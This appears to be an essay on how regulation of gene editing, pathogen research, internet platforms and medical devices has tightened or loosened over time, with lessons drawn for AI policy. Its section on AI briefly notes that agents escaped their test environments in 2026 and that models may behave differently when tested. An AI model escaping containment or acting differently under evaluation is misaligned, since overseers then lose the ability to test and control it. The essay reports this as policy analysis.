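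In 2018 the European Court of Justice held that the 2001 directive also covers plants made by gene editing, which can change a single letter of DNA. The directive exempts older methods with a long safety record, including exposing seeds to radiation and selecting from the resulting random mutations. A plant with one known change could face much stricter rules than a plant with thousands of unknown ones. Legislators had not decided on that outcome for gene editing, which barely existed when they drafted the directive.

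### Reform in Europe and a reversal in America

On 17 June 2026, the European Union adopted a regulation that relaxes its rules for some plants made with new genomic techniques, its term for gene editing and similar methods. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) explains that the law divides these plants into two categories. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and the law treats them like conventional plants once an authority has verified this. NGT-2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

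The regulation is expected to apply from 2028, two years after it enters into force. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce their own insecticide can't qualify as NGT-1, however small the genetic change. The reform also leaves out farm animals and microorganisms (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026). Agricultural and food companies welcomed the reform, which took more than eight years to negotiate. Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) complain that it takes basic rights from consumers, breeders and the food sector.

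The United States tried a similar reform earlier. In 2020 the Department of Agriculture exempted plants with genetic changes that conventional breeding could have achieved, and let developers decide whether a plant qualified. Farm and environmental groups sued. In December 2024 a federal court in California vacated the rule because the department had not adequately justified the exemptions, and the older regulations took effect again.

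### Why laboratory rules loosened and European crop rules did not

The simplest explanation is legal. NIH could revise its guidelines after one committee meeting, whereas changing a European directive requires a Commission proposal and the agreement of the Parliament and a large majority of national governments. A directive can therefore stay in force after the reasons for it have gone. But this does not explain why the same institutions managed to tighten the rules in 2001 and 2003.

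Politics explains more of that. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, which officials had long called safe. Shipments of modified soya reached European ports that autumn, when the public had little trust in regulators' assurances. The first modified crops also mainly benefited farmers and seed companies, in ways shoppers couldn't notice. By contrast, the prominent scientists who wanted looser laboratory rules could explain exactly which experiments they were unable to do.

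The two disputes also differed in how far evidence could settle them. Researchers needed only a few years to answer the factual question of whether K-12 can survive in the human gut. Many Europeans objected to modified crops because they opposed corporate control of seeds, worried about effects on wildlife or wanted to know what they were eating, and most of these objections could not be resolved by another feeding study.

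The United States has also had trouble relaxing its rules on genetically engineered crops, which suggests that Europe is not simply worse at revising them. The American framework of 1986 was lighter than Europe's from the start, yet the Department of Agriculture's main attempt to loosen its share of the rules failed in court. An agency that has spent decades treating a category of product as risky needs a well-documented reason to stop.

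### New restrictions on an old technology

Biologists are again asking for strict early rules, this time for mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet. Many biological molecules can take a left- or right-handed form, and living things use almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that immune systems might not recognise such an organism and natural predators might not be able to digest it, so it could spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that one could be created in ten to thirty years.

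In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" mirror life is a very bad idea. Scientists agree less about what to do. Some want a ban or heavy restrictions, while others think a ban is premature and worry that it could hinder research on mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may make good medicines.

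The Asilomar approach of working in containment until the evidence improves is less attractive here, because nobody has a mirror bacterium to test and one escape might be irreversible. Banning the final step of creating one, while leaving researchers free to study the separate molecules, would sacrifice little now. The ban would also come before any company depended on the organism for profit.

The US government has gone further. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes pathogens more harmful. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) banned federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and would produce any of seven results. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and bringing back an extinct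 one. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. An independent board must review projects when it is unclear whether the ban applies, and scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

One of the new policy's bans is similar to NIH's 1976 prohibition on experiments that would give microbes resistance to important drugs if the microbes did not acquire it naturally. NIH replaced that prohibition with prior review in 1982.

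Even some supporters of tighter control dislike the policy. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news report in *Science*, describes fears that the policy's vague wording will make the rules more complicated. In it, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, says the policy could prove too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall points out that researchers do experiments because they often cannot predict the results. NIH has kept 40 projects on hold since 2025. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic.

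A new capability explains the restriction on mirror life well, but it explains only part of the wider policy. Scientists have modified dangerous viruses for decades, and suspicion that Covid-19 came from a laboratory did much to change the politics. Safety obligations can rise because people take an old risk more seriously, whether or not the evidence for it has improved.

NIH is also rewriting the guidelines it first issued in 1976. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them from modified organisms to all biohazards, including natural pathogens, while removing paperwork for low-risk work. If NIH adopts the draft, laboratories that study natural pathogens could gain duties while those that work with harmless modified bacteria lose some.

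### How far the case applies to AI

Asilomar shows that strict early rules can be temporary, and people who favour such rules for AI cite it as a precedent. But several conditions made the Asilomar rules easy to impose and lift.

NIH could enforce its guidelines on universities such as Harvard by withholding grants, but it had no such hold over privately funded companies such as Genentech. Frontier AI developers also rely on private money, so a government needs legislation, or some other means such as conditions on its own purchases, to bind them. Biotechnology companies did comply voluntarily, but this is only mildly encouraging, because they did so while Congress was considering harsher laws and before they had products to protect.

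Biologists could also study the hazard safely by keeping bacteria in a sealed room and weakening them so that an escape would hardly matter. AI developers can likewise test a model without internet access or remove some of its abilities, but the agents that got out of their test environments in 2026 show that this containment is less dependable. Unlike a bacterium, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

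The most important difference is that K-12 stayed the same, as an approved drug does and a developer's latest model does not, so evidence from 1977 was still valid in 1981. The history is therefore a much stronger argument for lighter duties on an older, familiar model than on its successor. NIH itself relaxed the rules one host organism at a time and kept prior review for experiments with toxin genes.

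NIH also never had to respond to the harm people had feared. If the mouse experiment had shown a danger, the same procedure should have made the rules stricter, and nobody knows whether scientists who had spent years waiting to resume their work would have accepted that.

The new pathogen policy requires American biologists to get clearance before using federal money to build some organisms. For now, it exempts purely computational research in most cases, even when a scientist uses an AI model or other software to design a new biological agent, but it applies once someone plans to make the agent. The White House will convene a group to monitor how AI and biology interact.

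## Internet platforms: immunity for a young industry

Early American rules were strict for genetic engineering but lenient for internet platforms. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which freed platforms from most liability for what their users post and set no date or test for reconsidering. Several of the companies are now among the richest in the world, but the law's main sentence has not changed.

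### The Prodigy ruling

Before 1996, American defamation law distinguished publishers from distributors. A publisher, such as a newspaper, could be liable for a false statement it did not know it had printed, while a distributor, such as a bookshop, was liable only if it knew or had reason to know about it. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, an early online service, as a distributor because it had little control over what appeared there.

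The online service Prodigy advertised itself as family-oriented, screened messages for offensive language, and appointed volunteers and contractors who could delete them. When a user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud on a Prodigy message board, the firm sued for $200 million. Prodigy said it could not review all 60,000 messages it received each day, but Ain (1995), in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, ruled that its moderation made it a publisher. Ain expected customers to pay enough extra for a moderated service to cover the added legal risk. The brokerage later dropped the case in return for an apology, and its president eventually pleaded guilty to financial crimes.

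The two rulings together gave online services a reason not to moderate, since a service that deleted some offensive posts risked liability for all the others. The U.S. Congress responded in February 1996 with Section 230, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Under it, no online service counts as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided, and no service is liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. The person who wrote a post remains liable for it, and federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply.

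### How a court widened the immunity

In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The advertisement gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. AOL told Zeran it would remove the message, but more appeared, and within days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued, arguing that Section 230 mentions only publishers, so AOL could still be liable as a distributor that knew about the posts.

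Wilkinson (1997), in *Zeran v. America Online*, rejected this, reasoning that a distributor is one kind of publisher. He added that if a complaint were enough to create liability, a service would have to investigate every complaint quickly or delete the post, and anyone could silence a critic by complaining. Other courts followed his reading.

| Rule | A service moderates but misses a defamatory post | Someone reports the post and the service leaves it up |
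|---|---|---|
| Prodigy ruling, 1995 | Can be liable | Can be liable |
| Section 230, as read in Zeran's case | Immune | Immune |
| European Union directive, 2000 | Usually immune | Can be liable |

FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that the court went well beyond both the statute and its history. If so, Congress granted modest relief and the courts expanded it. Legislators who give a young industry a limited exemption can't assume it will stay as limited as they intended.

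### Whether Congress meant to help an infant industry

The House of Representatives debated the proposal on 4 August 1995. Congressional Record's *Text of Debate and Roll Call Vote from HR 1978* (1995) shows that most speakers were worried about children seeing pornography. They wanted parents to deal with the problem using filtering software, with help from companies that could moderate content without fear of lawsuits. The newness of the internet was a secondary reason for supporting the proposal. Christopher Cox, one of the two sponsors, called it "an absolutely brand-new technology" and warned that federal regulation would freeze or slow it. Edward Markey supported the proposal but hoped Congress would have "an opportunity down the line" to reconsider regulation as telephones, cable television and the internet merged.

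Section 230 sets no end date for the immunity. Its findings say that online services had already "flourished" with little regulation, and its stated policy is to preserve the existing free market. That is an odd basis for infant-industry relief, which Mill reserved for industries that could not yet compete unaided. It also gives no indication of when the relief should end, because an industry may continue to flourish for decades.

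The Clinton administration came closer to arguing that regulation should depend on the industry's stage of development. In July 1997 the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which asked governments to let the private sector lead and to avoid unnecessary rules. *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* said that rigid regulation of electronic payments was potentially harmful "at this early stage" but that the government might later have to act to protect consumers and keep payment systems sound. It also promised to update the strategy as technology and markets developed. President Clinton told federal agencies to be guided by these principles, according to the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997). The administration could revise this guidance on its own, but only Congress could amend the statute that gave platforms immunity.

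The framework also urged governments to agree quickly on keeping internet trade free of tariffs, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". It did not mention that companies might form an equally strong interest in keeping regulation light.

### Evidence that the immunity worked

In *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, Chander (2014) makes the fullest case that American law helped the industry. He asks readers to imagine an investor in 2005 considering a start-up that loses money but has millions of users sharing text, photos and videos. If the company were liable for what they shared, one lawsuit could destroy the investment. Section 230 removed much of that risk. A 1998 copyright law removed more by protecting hosts that take down infringing material when the copyright owner complains.

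Chander contrasts this with Europe, Japan and South Korea. Google and Yahoo kept their search servers outside Japan because they worried about Japanese copyright law, and a Japanese computer science professor advised students to publish their software abroad. He calls the American approach "a kind of cobbled industrial policy", because Congress, the courts and the president each contributed without a common plan. Chander acknowledges research funding from Google.

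The comparison makes it plausible that liability law mattered, but it can't show how much of the industry's success was due to Section 230. Chander considers liability, copyright and privacy law together, and the Japanese examples concern copyright, which Section 230 does not cover. The United States also had the largest venture capital industry, leading universities and a huge, mostly English-speaking market. Amazon, Yahoo and eBay started before Section 230 passed. China built platforms of comparable size while holding them responsible for users' posts, though it also kept out many foreign competitors. Chander warns that a law that works in one country may fail in another.

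A sudden change in the law provides clearer evidence of how legal risk affects investment. In 2008 an American appeals court ruled that the cable company Cablevision did not directly infringe copyright when customers recorded programmes on its servers. This reduced the legal risk for any company that stored customers' files. The economist Josh Lerner compared venture investment in cloud computing in the United States and Europe before and after the ruling. He estimated that the ruling led to an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion of American investment over two and a half years.

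This is good evidence that investors respond to liability, but it comes from one ruling in a fast-growing business, and American cloud companies may have been pulling ahead anyway. Lerner measured investment, not overall welfare, so the extra investment could have come partly at the expense of copyright owners. A ruling about recorded television is also weak evidence about duties to prevent physical harm.

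*The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230* (Inserra, 2026) cites a comparison by Mike Masnick, founder of the news site Techdirt. Masnick found that about 28% of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with just under 8% of digital music start-ups, which have less protection from liability under copyright law. But music start-ups also needed expensive licences from a few large record companies, which could explain much of the gap.

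Litigation costs are a better argument for the immunity. Inserra reports that getting a case dismissed at the start usually costs $15,000 to $40,000, while a case that continues can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars even if the company wins. Ten weak lawsuits a year might therefore cost a start-up $400,000 with the immunity and several million without it. Google could easily pay either amount. The argument supports lasting protection for small companies, but it became much weaker for the largest ones as they grew.

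### Harms that courts would not hear

*The Economist*, quoted in UC Davis School of Law's *Professor Chander Cited in The Economist*, called this treatment of internet firms "an implicit subsidy for a nascent industry". The people who get hurt provide the subsidy, as they would if restaurants were exempt from liability for fires. Chander accepts this and compares it with Horwitz's account of nineteenth-century judges.

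In 1992 a court held *Soldier of Fortune* magazine liable for millions of dollars over an advertisement that led to a contract killing. Under Section 230, a website that carried the same advertisement would probably have been immune. In 2008 the immunity barred a negligence claim against the social network MySpace by the family of a girl assaulted by a man she had met through the site. In 2019 it barred most of a suit against the dating app Grindr by a man whose former boyfriend had impersonated him there and sent more than 1,000 strangers to his home and workplace. The man said Grindr had ignored his repeated complaints.

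The immunity also weakened the financial reason to design products safely. An immune platform would pay to check users' ages, for example, only if skipping the checks would cost it more in lost customers or advertising.

Early dismissal also kept courts from learning much about what the platforms knew or could have done, because judges threw out many cases before the companies had to hand over internal documents. Dickinson and Frazier value lawsuits because they reveal such facts, but Section 230, a statute passed when the industry was young, stopped many lawsuits before they could do so.

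Nobody has measured the total harm caused by the immunity, but the law is not to blame for everything that went wrong on social media. Some claims against platforms would have failed even without it. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a suit that accused Twitter of helping terrorists by failing to remove enough of their posts, without relying on Section 230. European teenagers use the same apps, and their parents have many of the same complaints, although European law never gave platforms such complete protection.

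### Whether American law changed as the industry grew

In a footnote to *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, a federal appeals court ruling, Kozinski (2008) wrote that the internet was "no longer a fragile new means of communication" and that online businesses should therefore not get an unfair advantage over competitors that had to obey ordinary laws. Roommates.com, a website for people seeking flatmates, made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then filtered listings by the answers. Housing groups had sued it for discrimination.

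The footnote did not change the legal test. The court denied immunity because the website had "materially" contributed to the alleged illegality by requiring the answers, and that test would have applied just as well to a new industry. The court kept immunity in place for an open text box where users could write what they liked. Losing immunity means only that a company has to defend itself, and the website did so successfully in 2012, when the court decided that housing discrimination law does not cover the choice of a flatmate.

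The dissenting judges in 2008 thought only Congress should narrow the immunity, and Congress had approved the courts' broad reading in a 2002 report. A commentary on WILMap, a Stanford University site on internet liability, also criticized the footnote as showing that judges overestimated their knowledge of the information economy.

Congress has narrowed the immunity once, in April 2018, when it allowed state prosecutions and more civil suits over sex trafficking. It acted mainly because of Backpage, a classifieds site that carried advertisements for trafficked children. Federal agents had seized Backpage under existing powers five days before the president signed the law. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements rather than accept the new legal risk. By 2021 federal prosecutors had used the law's main new criminal offence only once. Inserra argues that the law silenced lawful conversation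 about sex, and the case does suggest that a poorly targeted exception to immunity can make platforms remove harmless material without catching many more criminals.

Members of Congress have since proposed repealing Section 230, including in a 2024 draft that would have ended it after 2025 and a Senate bill introduced in December 2025, but none of these proposals has passed. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* helps explain the deadlock. In 2015 about three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans thought technology companies were good for the country. Now both parties are unhappy with Section 230, but many Democrats want platforms to remove more and many Republicans want them to remove less. A law can therefore survive even if most legislators dislike it. Congress has found it easier to add a narrow duty alongside the immunity, as in a 2025 law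 that requires platforms to remove sexual images within 48 hours if the person shown did not consent to their publication.

The courts have done more to narrow the immunity. In 2021 an appeals court allowed parents to sue Snapchat over a feature that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car travelling at more than 100 miles an hour. The claim concerned Snapchat's own design and did not depend on what anyone had posted. Lawyers have since used the same reasoning against features such as endless scrolling.

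In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The companies said they would appeal. The verdicts do not bind other courts, but they show that platforms' duties can rise without a change to the text of their immunity. That change in duties took almost thirty years, and the victims in the earlier cases got nothing.

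### Europe's change of course

The European Union's directive of 2000 protected a host only if it did not know about illegal material or removed it promptly after finding out. It also barred governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, kept these principles and added duties that increase with size. All hosts must give people a way to report illegal material. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union must also assess the risks they create each year, act to reduce them and pay for an independent audit. The smallest companies are exempt from many of the duties. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission issued the first in December 2025, fining the social network X €120 million.

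Europe thus raised obligations as the platforms grew, but kept the immunity that small hosts rely on. This may have been easier because most of the companies affected were American, so European legislators had fewer local jobs and profits to worry about. The Act also came 22 years after the directive, and there is still little evidence on whether it has made users safer.

### Whether AI developers should get similar protection

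When chatbots spread in 2023, some lawyers argued that Section 230 already covered them. *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish* (Bailey, 2023) reports that Jess Miers, then at a technology trade group, compared ChatGPT to a search engine because it produced nothing until a user typed something. Miers thought small developers could not cope with the lawsuits they would face without this protection. Thierer also warned that year that generative AI would suffer without it. Bailey accused two senators who wanted to exclude AI from Section 230 of trying to strangle infants "in their cribs".

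Miers has since changed position. In *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026), Miers says that developers control their chatbots closely enough to be at least partial creators of the output, which puts them outside Section 230. Miers now wants a new immunity designed for AI, and finds it hard to justify liability when a developer took reasonable precautions and a user deliberately got around them. Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, has also said that it will not protect ChatGPT.

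The courts have not settled the question. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, notes that OpenAI won on ordinary defamation law, without invoking Section 230, when a radio host sued it because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement. A mother sued Character Technologies, claiming that a defective chatbot had contributed to her teenage son's suicide. The judge let the product claims proceed in 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

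Others worry that Congress will give AI developers an equivalent of Section 230 by a different route, preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues in *A New Section 230* (2025) that blocking state AI laws without a real federal replacement would repeat the mistake of 1996, because the political will to deal with an industry's harms may never appear once the industry has grown powerful.

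Carson told the Senate in March that Section 230 was a "meta-law", one that determines who will govern an industry rather than how (*Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, 2026). He said such a law is often the last major one because it determines who has the power to resist later corrections. He would accept preemption only if the preempted laws were replaced by a federal framework, such as liability standards that agencies can update or compulsory insurance priced by a system's capability and risk.

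The comparison with Section 230 fits some proposals better than others. A ten-year suspension of state laws would at least force a later debate, which Section 230 never did, although Congress has repeatedly extended other temporary exemptions. Preempting only AI-specific rules would also leave ordinary negligence law in place. The closest match is a recommendation in the White House's March 2026 AI framework. Tran explains that it would stop states from holding developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models, but states could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

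Platforms carried other people's speech, whereas AI developers make the system that produces the output. AOL had no part in writing the messages about Zeran and could not have tested their anonymous author beforehand. An AI developer chooses the training data, can test a model before release and can retrain it if it behaves badly. The developer cannot predict every answer, but carmakers are responsible for faulty brakes even though they cannot predict every crash.

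Section 230 also left victims able to sue the human author, at least in principle. But if a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, there may be no human author to sue. Brown quotes law professor Eugene Volokh's warning that immunity in that situation would "completely cut off any recourse" for the victim.

Deliberate misuse is more like the platform cases, because a user who tricks a model into helping with fraud is a separate wrongdoer. But that person may be as hard to find as the one who advertised the T-shirts, or unable to pay for the damage. A developer that was immune regardless of its precautions would have little financial reason to make misuse difficult. Legislators who want to protect developers from claims over misuse could make the protection depend on reasonable safeguards, as Miers's reasoning suggests, and let the standard rise as models become more capable.

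## Measured effects of stricter and looser rules on innovation and safety

Nobody can observe how American internet platforms would have grown without legal immunity, because there was no comparable group without it. Economists have found better comparisons in other industries, where a rule changed for some products but not for similar ones. They then check whether the two groups diverged. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally. Several of the best studies concern medical devices, because American law has a formal procedure for regulating them strictly at first and loosening the rules with experience.

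### How devices move between classes

Since 1976 the FDA has sorted medical devices into types, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, and placed each type in one of three classes. The maker of a Class I device generally only has to register its factory. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A Class III device needs FDA approval based on clinical evidence. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) cites an industry survey that put the average cost of meeting the FDA's requirements at $24 million for Class II and $75 million for Class III.

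The FDA puts a device unlike anything on the market in Class III by default, because its risks are unknown. Since 1997, makers have been able to petition for a lower class immediately. *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation* (2026) examines a programme that Congress wrote into law in 2016 to give some novel devices more flexible treatment. Otherwise, a device type stays in Class III until the FDA decides, based on experience, to move it to a lower class. For contact lenses, this took nearly a decade, largely because the FDA was relying on data that belonged to the manufacturers.

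### What happened after reclassification

Rogers studied 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and a larger group that it moved from Class II to Class I. He compared them with similar types whose class did not change.

| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up at least 140% | Up 62%, but uncertain |
| New firms entering | Up 600% | Up 72% |
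| Price of procedures using the device | Little change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries | No clear change | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

Some of the percentage increases start from very small numbers. A 600% increase in new firms means that a device type went from attracting one new firm every ten years to attracting about seven. After a move to Class II, the least experienced companies submitted about 850% more new devices, while the most experienced submitted about 50% more.

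The evidence on injuries is weaker for the move out of Class III. Rogers's preferred comparison suggests hospitalisations may have risen, but he could not adjust for how often doctors used these devices. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, described an earlier draft's results on injuries as "mixed signs, somewhat noisy". The FDA also chose to reclassify device types it considered relatively safe, so the study cannot show what would happen if the FDA relaxed the rules for all device types.

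Rogers then asked whether the results depended on how long a device type had been on the market. After a move to Class II, serious cases tended to become a larger share of all injury reports if the type was less than about 30 years old, and a smaller share if it was older. For a move to Class I, the cutoff was about 63 years. After a move to Class II, patents increased most for the youngest types.

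Strict rules therefore seem to reduce innovation more when a technology is young, but they also seem to prevent more harm at that stage. A legislator who considers only the lost innovation will relax the rules too early. The exact ages deserve little weight, because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered estimates, and the pattern for moves to Class I could easily be chance when injuries are measured another way. The ages are even less useful for deciding when to change AI rules, because AI models change much faster than catheters.

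### The longer wait for the first firm

The economist Ariel Stern found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in review than later entrants. Those figures imply reviews of roughly 28 months for the first company and 21 months for later ones. She estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

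Stern found that medical device approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. Some defibrillators waited longer because the FDA had given them a new product code, even though it had years of experience with defibrillators, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*. Clear instructions seem to speed up approval. After the FDA published formal guidance for nine kinds of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*.

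Nine cases is a small sample, and the FDA may have written guidance for the devices it already understood best. Pioneering devices may also be harder to assess in ways that Stern's measures of novelty did not capture. Still, the results suggest that part of the extra burden on a new field comes from not knowing what the regulator wants. A regulator can reduce that part by specifying what evidence it will accept, without requiring less evidence.

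Schuett and colleagues advise starting with broad principles and writing specific rules later. One difficulty is that the first developer has to pay to find out what a broad principle means, which large companies can afford more easily. In an early draft, Stern (2014) found that companies short of money were 25–52% less common among pioneers than among followers.

### How much testing serves patients

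Testing before sale can leave people better off even though they wait longer for the product. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed artery, from 2004 to 2013. Europe let companies sell a stent once a private body had certified its safety. The United States also required evidence that it worked, usually from a large trial. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11, and a stent sold in both places reached Europe about ten months earlier. But 20% of the stents sold only in Europe had a published trial, compared with 85% of those the FDA approved.

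Many stents were on sale in Europe while their makers were still testing them for the FDA, so Grennan and Town could observe how European doctors responded to the American evidence. When a stent was in an American trial, its use in Europe rose and became steadier. Use of stents without such trials showed neither change, even though doctors were implanting them every day.

Doctors thus learned a lot from trials but almost nothing from ordinary use, because patients who receive different stents differ in other ways too, and nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient had and how they fared. Gans's model assumes that wider use makes harm more likely to be discovered, and Wildavsky's trial-and-error approach requires something similar, but in this market that discovery did not happen by itself.

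Grennan and Town used these results to estimate how many months of trials beyond what Europe required would maximise the combined benefit to patients and manufacturers. The lower figure in each row below applies if companies abandon products whose profits would not cover the trials, and the higher figure applies if they do not.

| Assumption | Best length of extra trials |
|---|---|
| The stent market as it was | 16–17 months |
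| Half as much uncertainty about quality | 0–1 months |
| Twice as much uncertainty about quality | 18–19 months |
| No older stents available | 7–8 months |
| Trials one-fifth as informative | 0–1 months |
| Trials five times as informative | 9–11 months |

American testing practice was close to the best policy, and Europe tested too little. Peltzman reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the 1962 drug law, though he studied a different product and period. Europe's leniency also did less harm than it appeared to, because European doctors could read the American results. Europeans would have been 6.4% worse off if the United States had tested as little as Europe. A country with light AI rules might also benefit from tests that a stricter country requires, if developers publish the results.

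The table helps to explain why arguments about timing are rarely conclusive. A young field usually has more uncertain products, which favours longer testing, and fewer good alternatives, which favours shorter testing. The row on uninformative trials may matter most for AI. If a test provides little information about how a model will behave in use, requiring more months of it achieves almost nothing, and the money would be better spent on improving the test first.

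Monitoring after sale could replace some of the earlier testing. Grennan and Town estimate that if monitoring were as informative as a trial and cost nothing extra, no additional trials would be needed before sale and the total benefit would be up to 18% higher. That is an upper limit, since good monitoring is expensive. Both regions required proof of safety, so the study does not measure the effect of having no such rule.

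In 2017, Europe decided to require more data on high-risk medical devices. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, notes that until recently the claim that the resulting delays reduced innovation rested largely on companies' own accounts. It describes a new economic model in which delay matters because it uses up patent life. In that model, three more years of protection for Class III devices would raise development effort by about 13%. A government could in principle keep a strict test and compensate companies for the time it takes.

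### When liability replaces prior review

Rogers's most surprising result is that hospitalisations fell after devices moved to Class I. He attributes this largely to liability. In the 1990s, a company that had satisfied the FDA's Class II requirements could often use this as a defence in court. Moving a device to Class I removed both the review and the defence, so the company faced greater liability for an unsafe product.

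Two further findings support this explanation. Safety improved mostly at large companies, which could not easily escape a judgment through bankruptcy. And in 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices, whose makers had already lost the legal defence, and safety did not improve. If competition or new inventions had caused the earlier gains, safety should have improved again.

These were familiar, low-risk products. Courts could tell what had gone wrong with them, and a large company could usually pay the damages. For small companies, Rogers suggests compulsory insurance, which would give an insurer a reason to check their products.

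Lawsuits can also change what companies make. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. During a major lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to introduce a product in the category the lawsuit concerned, but applications recovered afterwards. The companies did not slow down in other categories or file fewer patents, and the devices they introduced during and after a lawsuit were safer than their earlier ones.

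The same study shows that liability depends on disclosure. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA kept injury reports covering 100 product categories in a separate collection closed to the public. Galasso and Luo found that the availability of such reports substantially affected the likelihood of a lawsuit. If a legislature replaced prior review of AI models with liability but let developers keep their incident reports secret, it would weaken the safeguard it was relying on.

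### Implant makers and their suppliers

Liability did much more damage to innovation when it fell on companies that knew little about the product. In the late 1980s, faulty jaw implants made by Vitek harmed many patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the polymer. Similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed. Implant makers accounted for a tiny part of the suppliers' sales, and several suppliers decided to stop selling to them. The appendix to Galasso and Luo's study reproduces a January 1993 letter in which DuPont told implant makers that the costs of dealing with them had become "unpredictable and excessive".

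*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents on implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents on other medical devices. A 2019 draft estimated that patenting on implants fell by 36% after 1990. American companies reduced their patenting much more than foreign companies, which could more easily buy from suppliers abroad. This difference is evidence against the alternative explanation that patients had become afraid of implants. DuPont's own research on polymers did not suffer.

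In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of raw materials from liability for implants, as long as they had no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and the material itself was not defective. Within four or five years, implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo call this evidence "only suggestive", because implant makers had also found new suppliers and arranged better insurance. Patenting did not later surge to make up for the lost years, so the missing inventions had probably not just been postponed. In their draft, Galasso and Luo value the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the injuries some of them would have caused.

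The 1998 law was much narrower than Section 230. An injured patient could still sue the company that designed the implant, which was also the company best able to make it safer. The equivalent for AI might protect a chip maker or cloud company that had no role in building a model, but it would not protect the model's developer. However, a developer could be in DuPont's position with its own customers. If hospitals brought in 1% of its revenue and most of its lawsuits, it might stop selling to them.

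The broader evidence does not show that liability usually discourages invention. Galasso and Luo cite a study of large American companies in the 1980s, in which those with higher liability costs tended to spend more on research. In earlier work, they found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors then had less reason to want safer equipment. The implant case shows that liability can discourage invention when the risk is unpredictable, the makers may go bankrupt and the company that would then have to pay can easily leave the market. These conditions are more likely in new industries with many start-ups, including AI, than in old ones.

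### Europe's data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits how companies use personal data and lets regulators fine them up to 4% of annual revenue. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture investment in the European Union with investment in the United States and elsewhere. After the law took effect, European start-ups closed fewer deals and raised less money. The decline was sharpest for newer companies and for those that depended on data or sold to consumers.

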